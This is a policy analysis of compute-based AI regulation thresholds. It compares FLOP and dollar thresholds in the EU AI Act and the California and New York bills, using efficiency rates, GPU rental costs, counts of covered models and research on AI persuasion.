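Training compute is a poor guide to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. A tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable effect of compute.

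Changes that needed little or no extra pre-training had larger effects. The last column below converts each effect into an equivalent increase in training compute, at 1.59 points per tenfold increase. The ranges come from the interval for that slope.

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 replies | 2.3 points | 29× (12× to 150×) |
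| Prompting the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 28× (12× to 140×) |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 points | 160× (44× to 1,900×) |

As with the techniques from 2023, the compute equivalents are large mainly because extra pre-training improves persuasion so little. They don't mean that each model update cuts the compute needed for persuasion by a factor of 160.

Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B with about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The reply-selection method raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took about 50 times as much training compute. But the model that chose among Llama's replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system still depended on a large training run. The experiment didn't test whether a small model could choose as well, which is an important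 question for thresholds.

Earlier work also found little benefit from scale. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared single messages written by 24 models on ten US political issues. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The difference seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, so scale adds little once a small model can do that.

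Later experiments help explain why. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) found that AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, largely by producing more information more quickly. Coached experts could tie with a system limited to human writing speed and length. Small models also write quickly, so they probably share much of this advantage, though they may recall some facts wrongly. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

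### Where the general rate fits

The general rate is probably most useful for short cyber tasks, because they draw on the coding and reasoning skills that benchmarks measure, and open models catch up on them about as quickly as they do in general. A regulator could reasonably use 3× to 10× a year for these tasks, with the same wide error bars. When planning for how soon small models will carry out long attacks on their own, the lower end of that range is safer to assume, but a published set of tools could suddenly shorten the delay.

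Forecasts for biology need at least two rates of decline in training compute. The compute needed for textbook knowledge and routine troubleshooting seems to fall about as fast as the compute needed for general ability, and open models have already passed the expert reference scores. The compute needed for rare or unpublished knowledge appears to fall more slowly, so a forecast that assumes a 10× drop each year would probably predict the spread of that knowledge too early. Specialised biological models need their own starting point and their own estimate of r, but the 10^23 threshold only gave them a different number, without a separate rate.

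The general rate of efficiency improvement is most misleading for persuasion. Llama-3.1-8B was trained with about a thirteenth of the compute set by the EU threshold, and changing the prompt can affect persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in compute. Lowering the threshold by a factor of r each year wouldn't restore coverage, because many persuasive models were never above it.

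## Does a threshold set in dollars last longer than one set in FLOP?

Legislators can also set a threshold in dollars, covering models that cost more than a fixed sum to train. California's legislature tried this in 2024 and New York's in 2025, both with a figure of $100 million. A dollar threshold normally loses coverage of a given capability faster than a FLOP threshold does, because cheaper chips and more efficient training both reduce the cost of reaching that capability, while only more efficient training reduces the FLOP needed. However, chip rental prices rose in late 2025 and 2026, which slowed the loss.

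### What 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP cost

The cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it takes multiplied by the price of a chip-hour:

cost = C × price per chip-hour / (3,600 × peak speed × utilisation)

C is training compute, peak speed is in FLOP/s, and utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. At 25% utilisation, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for pre-training, an H100 performs 9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 11 million chip-hours.

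EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 rental deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74 and 25% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $30 million and 10^26 FLOP about $300 million.

Owning the chips is much cheaper than renting them. Epoch AI puts the purchase price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, or 74 cents an hour over four years of constant use. That excludes servers, networking, electricity and buildings, but owning is still cheaper when they are included. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reports in *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) that cloud companies recover the cost of a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, in about nine months at current rents.

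| Price used | Per H100-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the chip alone, over four years | $0.74 | $6 to $14 million | $60 to $140 million |
| Actual rental deals | $2.74 | $22 to $51 million | $220 to $510 million |
| Advertised rents | $3.53 | $28 to $65 million | $280 to $650 million |

Each range runs from the cost at 35% utilisation to the cost at 15%. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP could therefore cost its developer less than $100 million or more than six times that, depending on who owns the chips and how fully they are used.

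### Two rates of decline

Let h be the factor by which the number of operations a dollar buys grows each year. The dollars needed for a capability equal the FLOP needed divided by the FLOP per dollar. Each year the FLOP needed falls by a factor of r and the FLOP per dollar rises by a factor of h, so after t years the cost is

M(t) = M0 × (r × h)^(−t)

M0 is the cost at the start. The time for a k-fold fall is

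t = ln k / (ln r + ln h)

For a FLOP threshold, the ln h term drops out.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives the same growth rate for a developer whose budget never changes. The developer's effective compute, meaning actual compute multiplied by the gains from better methods and data, grows by r × h a year. Some dangers are fully present once a model reaches a certain level of capability, such as being able to reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A fixed budget will eventually buy that level, however far ahead the leading developers are by then. This argument assumes that leading companies don't keep their best methods to themselves.

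Two recent studies give similar values of h. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years and their release prices roughly every 5.03 years. Speed therefore grew 1.62-fold a year and price 1.15-fold, so h is about 1.4. Epoch AI weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it and found that performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

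| r | Tenfold time, FLOP threshold | Dollar threshold, h = 1.4 | Dollar threshold, h = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 0.87 years | 0.85 years |
| 60 | 0.56 years | 0.52 years | 0.51 years |

The choice of unit matters most when efficiency progress is slow. At r = 2, the tenfold time is more than a year shorter for a dollar threshold than for a FLOP threshold, but at r = 10 it is less than two months shorter. For most plausible rates, uncertainty about r matters far more than the choice of unit.

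Hardware progress is also uneven. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At r = 3, the tenfold time would be 2.0 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one.

Epoch AI's h may also be too low for this purpose, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, whereas the European Commission counts them equally. Under the Commission's count, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can get about twice as many FLOP from the same chip. Under Epoch AI's, the total doesn't change. Better utilisation has a similar effect, since it lowers the cost of training without reducing the number of operations. Both gains have limits, so they are better treated as occasional jumps in h than as a permanently higher rate.

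### When rents rise

Both estimates of h use purchase prices, but the dollar tests that legislators have written use cloud rents, which have not followed purchase prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If r was 3, the FLOP needed for a given capability fell by more than a third in those five months, but the cost of renting H100s to perform them fell by only about an eighth. A dollar threshold based on these rents would have lost coverage much more slowly than a FLOP threshold.

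Renting newer chips didn't necessarily avoid the shortage. 中财网, citing the data company Ornn, reports that the rent for a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour over about three months. A B200 performs roughly 2.25 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so $8.92 is equivalent to about $4 per H100-hour, well above the $2.74 in October's deals. The two prices come from different indexes, but they are consistent with SemiAnalysis' observation that the older chip can still be the better value for training. SemiAnalysis also found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. For them h was 1, so a dollar threshold would have lasted as long as a FLOP threshold.

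It would be unwise to count on high rents lasting. They give cloud companies a reason to buy more chips, and rents should eventually follow the falling cost of hardware. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks, but the indexes 中财网 cites show spot rents steady after one small dip. An h of 1.4 to 1.5 is still the more reasonable assumption over several years, though h could easily be below 1 in a single year.

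### A dollar rule gathers fewer models

Falling prices have the opposite effect on the number of covered models. Suppose a regulator sets a FLOP threshold at 10^26 and a dollar threshold at the price of 10^26 FLOP on the same day. With h at 1.49, the same money buys 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 3.3 × 10^26 after three. A developer who trains a new model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP every year stays above the FLOP threshold indefinitely but falls below the dollar threshold after 1.7 years.

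A growing developer also reaches a dollar threshold later than a FLOP threshold. If its largest training run starts at a quarter of both thresholds and the compute grows fourfold a year, the long-run trend for notable models, it reaches the FLOP threshold after one year. Its spending grows only 2.7-fold a year, because part of the growth in compute comes from cheaper chips, so it reaches the dollar threshold after 1.4 years.

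Models that drop out of a dollar threshold's coverage are no less capable than before. After three years at r = 3, a run just below the FLOP threshold can match what once took 27 times as much compute, and a run just below the dollar threshold can match what once took 89 times as much. A dollar threshold is therefore better for a law aimed at the few biggest spenders, but worse for one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability.

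### What the Californian and New York bills measured

An early version of California's bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, had no dollar figure. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly. As training became more efficient, the second provision would have still covered models that reached similar performance with less compute, but someone would have had to judge which models qualified.

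The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), left that provision out and added a cost test. It covered a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only if renting that compute at average cloud prices would have cost more than $100 million when training began. The developer had to reasonably estimate this cost from market prices, regardless of what it actually paid. Because a model had to meet both tests, the dollar figure could only exclude models. At October's rents it would have excluded none, because 10^26 FLOP cost about three times the limit. If h is 1.49, the cost will fall to $100 million in about 2.8 years, after which the dollar test would determine which models the law covered.

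The bill also let a state agency change the FLOP threshold from 2027 onward, but not the $100 million threshold, which rose automatically with consumer prices. If the agency had lowered the FLOP threshold to keep up with efficiency progress, the dollar threshold would soon have limited the effect. At current compute rental prices, $100 million buys about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so lowering the FLOP threshold below that would have covered no additional models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, raising concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley (2024).

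New York's RAISE Act originally used a similar pair of tests. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a "frontier model" had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A "large developer" had to have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models. The total-spending requirement excluded no one who had trained an ordinary frontier model, since that model alone had cost more than $100 million.

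The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, even if they used less than 10^26 FLOP. At current rental prices, $5 million buys about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU threshold. The $100 million total would still have mattered for a developer who had only distilled models.

In 2026, New York replaced the RAISE Act's cost tests with the revenue test from California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed bill, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A "large frontier developer" is now one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that a model now counts as a frontier model based on its FLOP alone. Companies with less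 revenue still have some duties, but the law firm Davis Polk points out that the most onerous ones apply only above $500 million.

| Text | Dollar figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | $100 million | training compute for one model, at average cloud prices |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | $100 million | final training run of one model, at published cloud prices |
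| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | $100 million | total compute cost of a developer's frontier models |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | $5 million | compute for one distilled model |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | $500 million | a company's revenue in the previous calendar year |

Neither r nor h changes a company's revenue, so the revenue test doesn't lose coverage the way a cost test does. But it applies only to companies that also meet the 10^26 FLOP test, which still loses coverage at rate r. The revenue test can also miss a start-up that trains a very large model with investors' money before it has many customers. As 10^26 FLOP becomes cheaper, more companies with less than $500 million in revenue will be able to afford it, and only the lighter duties will apply to their models.

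### Inflation, discounts and checking the bill

General inflation has little effect on how long a dollar threshold lasts. Epoch AI's value for h is 1.49 when adjusted for inflation and 1.45 when not. At r = 3, linking the threshold to consumer prices shortens the tenfold time by about ten days, because the threshold rises slightly with prices.

The price of compute is a bigger problem. October's advertised rents were 29% above those in actual deals, a gap about as large as the error the European Commission allows in an entire compute estimate. Most H100s and similar chips are rented under private contracts of six months or more, according to SemiAnalysis, and customers may not pay the posted prices. Price changes also vary with contract length. From May to November 2026, B200 rents rose 28% on the spot market, 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts, according to Silicon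 Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. A developer close to the threshold could choose among several defensible average prices.

Whether a model crosses a dollar threshold can also depend on when its training starts. The same run of 50 million H100-hours would have cost $85 million at the one-year rate in October 2025 and $118 million at the one-year rate in March 2026.

If a statute named a public index of compute prices, developers would have less room to choose which price to apply, but a dollar threshold would still move with the rental market. 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reports that S&P Global's commodities division has begun publishing 16 daily prices for Nvidia chips. These cover on-demand and interruptible rentals but not the long contracts that large developers prefer. The exchange operator CME has announced plans for futures on H100 and B200 rents,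 which Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, describes as giving compute a public reference price.

Using market prices instead of actual spending does have one advantage, which is that it treats developers alike even though some get their chips much more cheaply than others. Google designs its own chips and pays roughly what they cost to make. In Epoch AI's data, its TPU v6e delivers, on paper, nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at Nvidia's price. A threshold based on actual spending could therefore let Google train a much larger model than a company that rents chips, with both staying under the threshold.

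Legislators also have to decide which compute spending to count. The New York State Senate first defined compute cost as the cost of the compute used to train a model, but the version it later passed narrowed this to the "final training run". Epoch AI has found that final runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research compute, so a threshold based on total research cost would cover much smaller models. If a developer spends three dollars on experiments for every dollar on the final run, a $100 million limit on the total corresponds to a final run of $25 million. The wider measure would reflect what it takes to develop a new model, but a regulator would have to decide which of a company's experiments belong to which model. Developers who copy published methods would also need fewer experiments, so the wider measure would tend to miss them.

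*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes FLOP as easy to estimate and verify. A cost test at market prices is also somewhat harder to apply, because the regulator still needs the number and type of chips and how long they ran, which is nearly enough to estimate FLOP, and must then settle on a price. A developer who plans a run months ahead may not know that price until training starts.

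## How have the thresholds chosen in 2023 aged?

California and New York dropped their tests of training cost but kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which came from a presidential order of October 2023. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 less than two months after that order. When the order appeared, 10^26 was almost five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, the largest model then known. It is now about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. The EU's threshold was about half of GPT-4's estimated total and is now a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

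### Two provisional numbers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the US threshold at 10^26 operations. As Heim and Koessler describe it, a company had to tell the government about any current or planned training run above that number, report how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. The order gave no reason for the number, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a fuller definition. No known model had used that much compute, so in practice the threshold gave the government early warning of the next generation of models and placed no burden on those already in use.

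The EU's threshold came out of a more contentious negotiation. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the regulation of foundation model developers as one of the most heavily lobbied topics in the talks. The talks ended on 8 December 2023 with a new legal category, general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission says the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that the Commission may change the number so that it still does. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Act "initially" sets this threshold, and puts the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros.

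Unlike the US threshold, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was low enough to cover existing models. Kumar and Manning count four models from 2023 above it. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo and 5.0 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced two days before the EU deal. Inflection-2's developer reported using 10^25 FLOP, right at the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) conclude that legislators probably chose the number to capture the most capable models of the time, in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre. That seems likely, given how closely the threshold fits the models of late 2023.

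### What happened to 10^26

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, the first model estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). No model released while the order was in force is publicly known to have crossed the threshold. But the reporting duty also covered planned training, so the government may have learned of runs above the threshold before the public did.

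In its last days, the Biden administration also used 10^26 FLOP to define "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind those rules. California used the same threshold in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act also uses it and takes effect in January 2027.

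The compute threshold in SB 53 is harder to change than the one in SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have let a state agency update it. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

### The EU's number and its new powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission says providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

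The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025, it planned to brief member states on an update that September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the classification. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

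That simplification went ahead without a higher threshold. When the Commission proposed it in November 2025, the technology industry group CCIA complained that the proposal missed the chance to raise an "outdated" number (Euronews, 2025). The resulting regulation, adopted in May 2026, addresses problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The main changes named in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* are later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and more enforcement powers for the Commission's AI Office. Neither source mentions a change to the compute threshold.

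As of April 2026, the Commission hadn't committed to updating the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It therefore appears unchanged in December 2026, three years after negotiators agreed on it.

The Commission can also correct individual cases. If a provider convinces it that a model above 10^25 FLOP is less capable than the most advanced models, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. It can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In doing so, it can consider how many people use the model, how easily its use can grow and which tools it can operate.

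The Commission can designate a model only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and that standard rises every year. A 2026 model that only matches GPT-4 wouldn't qualify on capability, however worrying GPT-4's abilities seemed in 2023. The Commission can designate an unusually efficient rival to today's leading models, or a small model with a huge number of users, but it can't use designation to regain coverage of every model at a fixed level of ability.

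Some rules still apply to models below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. These duties don't include testing for dangerous abilities.

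### How many models are above each threshold?

The most detailed public count is Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that they were above it. Only nine of the 33 have what it calls high-precision estimates. Ten are speculative, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. Epoch AI gives no number for these two and includes them based on their apparent predecessors and OpenAI's resources.

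Epoch AI's estimates put two models on the list above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. For Opus 4, it considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible. Grok 4 would be a third.

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models by assuming that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers use 40% of it to train models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divide this training compute among large and small training runs in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table combines past counts with their median forecasts and 90% ranges.

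| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 | count |
| April 2025 | about 30 | 2 | count |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | count |
| End of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | forecast |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | forecast |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | forecast |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | forecast |

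The median forecast was for 23 models above the EU threshold at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, so the mid-2025 count of 33 is almost exactly on track. If growth has stayed on that path, about 77 models are now above the EU threshold, nearly half of the 165 forecast for the end of 2028. About 24 would be above the Californian threshold, less than a third of the 81 forecast for the same date.

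Epoch AI also forecast how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, based on developers' investment in their largest computing clusters. It expected about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by 2030. The estimate of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, but both forecasts rely on the same database and assume that training compute keeps growing more than fourfold a year.

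The number of models above 10^26 FLOP may be lower than forecast. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 includes two models above 10^27 FLOP, but the largest run known to Epoch AI used half that much compute. OpenAI also used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But leading developers disclose little, so there may be larger runs that no count includes.

Neither forecast gives the number of models a regulator has to supervise. Some Chinese models aren't offered in the EU, and nearly every model on the mid-2025 list has until August 2027 to comply. Subtracting those 33 from the forecast of 77 leaves about 44 newer models. Companies that substantially modify someone else's model could add to the total. Kumar and Manning weren't sure whether video generators would count as general-purpose models, but the Commission's later guidelines include them. OpenAI's Sora and Google's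 Veo models are therefore probably covered, if the speculative estimates of their compute are right.

The forecasts prepared for the Commission were much less certain. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, the lowest bound of their intervals was 25 models and the highest was 2,007.

### Testing coverage before and after

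In late 2023, all known models at GPT-4's level had used more than 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold covered them all. Within about a year, models below the threshold began to reach that level. Two examples come from the models Epoch AI used to check its score-based compute estimates. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, scored like a model trained with 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as GPT-4, but had used about 6.3 × 10^24. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but had used 7.9 × 10^24.

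A regulator looking only at scores would have put both models above the threshold, but their training compute was below it. Neither example is conclusive alone, because these estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.2. If Llama 3 70B matched GPT-4, the compute needed for that performance fell about 3.3-fold in 13 months, or roughly 3× a year.

Most of the fall in required compute came later. In Scher's data, the compute needed to match GPT-4's score declined about 170-fold between March 2023 and July 2025. That takes it from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^23, which is about one-eightieth of the EU threshold and barely above the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose.

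The compute needed to match GPT-4 has probably fallen further since. If it fell 3× a year, it would now be about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and at 10× a year, about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. These are extrapolations, and developers may have had little reason to train a model that small just to match GPT-4.

The Californian threshold stopped covering the ability level of its first models even faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week after Grok 3 came out and used an estimated third of 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold covered that level of general ability for a week at most. It covered Grok 4's level for about a month, until GPT-5 came out, if the speculative estimate that GPT-5 used roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP is right.

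The table shows how far some of the matching models fell below the threshold that the original model had crossed. All the compute figures are estimates.

| Level first reached by | Matched by | Compute of the match | Distance below the threshold | Basis for the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 times below 10^25 | model size and data |
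| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Scher's trend, July 2025 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 80 times below 10^25 | line fitted to several models |
| Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 times below 10^26 | reported training cost |
| Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Qwen 3.5 Flash, February 2026 | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 130 times below 10^26 | assumed from a similar model |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 17 times below 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |

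The Qwen comparison is indirect, through Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 are also below the EU threshold, so a developer could match the first models above 10^26 FLOP within a year without crossing either threshold.

Coverage also depends on how many models are in the gap. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, roughly 290 of which were below 10^25. Even if all 33 models on its list of those above 10^25 matched GPT-4, which is an assumption generous to the EU threshold, the threshold already covered less than half of the models at that level if just one in eight of the 290 also matched it.

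### Too many models and too few

The EU threshold has done fairly well at its stated purpose of catching the most advanced models. By Epoch AI's estimates, the leading closed models of 2024 and 2025 were above it, and more efficient models such as Kimi K2.5 usually came out some months after the leaders. But the threshold no longer catches only the most advanced models. The list of 33 includes Inflection-2.5, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, which were all trained with about 10^25 FLOP and were not leading models by 2026.

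This is the basis for the complaint that the EU's threshold catches too many models. The only European developer on the list is France's Mistral, whose Mistral Large is estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which may help explain France's interest in a higher threshold. Staffing is also a concern, because the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That would be less than one person for each of the about 44 newer models above the threshold.

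Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, mainly because the current one would cover older models that probably don't pose systemic risks. They want regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to review the threshold twice a year. Their threshold would have cut the mid-2025 list from 33 models to two.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP may be too high. It would have excluded GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and probably GPT-5, which was among the most capable models when OpenAI released it. Estimates of GPT-5's training compute are uncertain enough that it could be on either side of the threshold, so whether a leading model is covered could depend on details that only its developer knows. California and New York already use this threshold, so they face the same problem.

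The study also suggests that, on current trends, regulators would need to raise the threshold four- to fivefold a year to keep pace with training compute. Had the EU done this from December 2023, the threshold would now be between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, above every training run that Epoch AI has identified. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known run would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, low enough to include GPT-5. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35. That is close to the number Erben and colleagues want, but a single unusually large or undisclosed run could distort the threshold.

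The opposite complaint is that the thresholds miss capable models. The European Commission acknowledges that some models below its threshold may pose systemic risks because of how many people they reach or the software built around them. If the goal was for the EU to keep watching every model as capable as those of late 2023, the threshold has failed. Restoring that coverage in mid-2025 would have required lowering the threshold to about 10^23 FLOP, which would have brought in at least 324 models, roughly ten times as many as before.

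Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other regulatory tools as capabilities spread. They argue this partly on the grounds that training compute has been growing faster than efficiency, though they stress how uncertain the measurements are. The direct comparisons since 2023 suggest that efficiency has since been improving faster, at least for matching an existing model. The compute needed to do that has been falling by about 10× a year, roughly twice as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs was growing.

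## Does training compute still predict what a model can do and how risky it is?

A compute threshold makes sense only if training compute is a useful guide to risk. A fixed threshold relies on three assumptions. The first is that, among models released at about the same time, those trained with more compute are more capable. The second is that a given amount of compute produces roughly the same capability from one year to the next. The third is that more capable models are more dangerous. The evidence is fairly good for the first, poor for the second and mixed for the third.

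### Models released at about the same time

The most detailed test comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight. Their measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with scores corrected for guessing. They fitted the equation

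logit(score) = β0 + β × log C + period + developer + model

C is training compute, calculated with the usual formula, and the logarithm is base 10. The period term captures improvements that all developers share. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantages (the "secret sauce" of the title), such as better data or stronger teacher models, and the model term captures whatever remains.

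The estimated β was 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and the release period about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among the ten main developers, compute explained 45% of the variation.

Compute is the best single predictor in the data, but it is imprecise. Prediction was also easier because the models varied so widely in compute, with those at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Compute would probably explain much less of the variation among models within a factor of ten of a legal threshold.

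Dividing a developer's effect by β gives its efficiency as a multiple of compute. Compared with small developers as a group, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. Taken literally, these estimates imply that if a small developer needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a given score, DeepSeek would need 4.3 × 10^25 and Microsoft 1.7 × 10^24. The three models would be equally capable, but the small developer's would be at the Californian threshold, DeepSeek's between the two thresholds and Microsoft's well below both.

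The figure for Microsoft probably wouldn't hold at that scale. Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that companies focused on small models are more efficient, and the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose models matter most for a threshold, weren't statistically significant. Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer. With developer and period held constant, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. Both gaps are wider than the tenfold difference between the EU and Californian thresholds.

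Some of this spread is measurement error. The study lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for all 671 billion of its parameters. Only 37 billion are active for each token, and counting only those gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-eighteenth as much. The study therefore makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is.

### The same compute in different years

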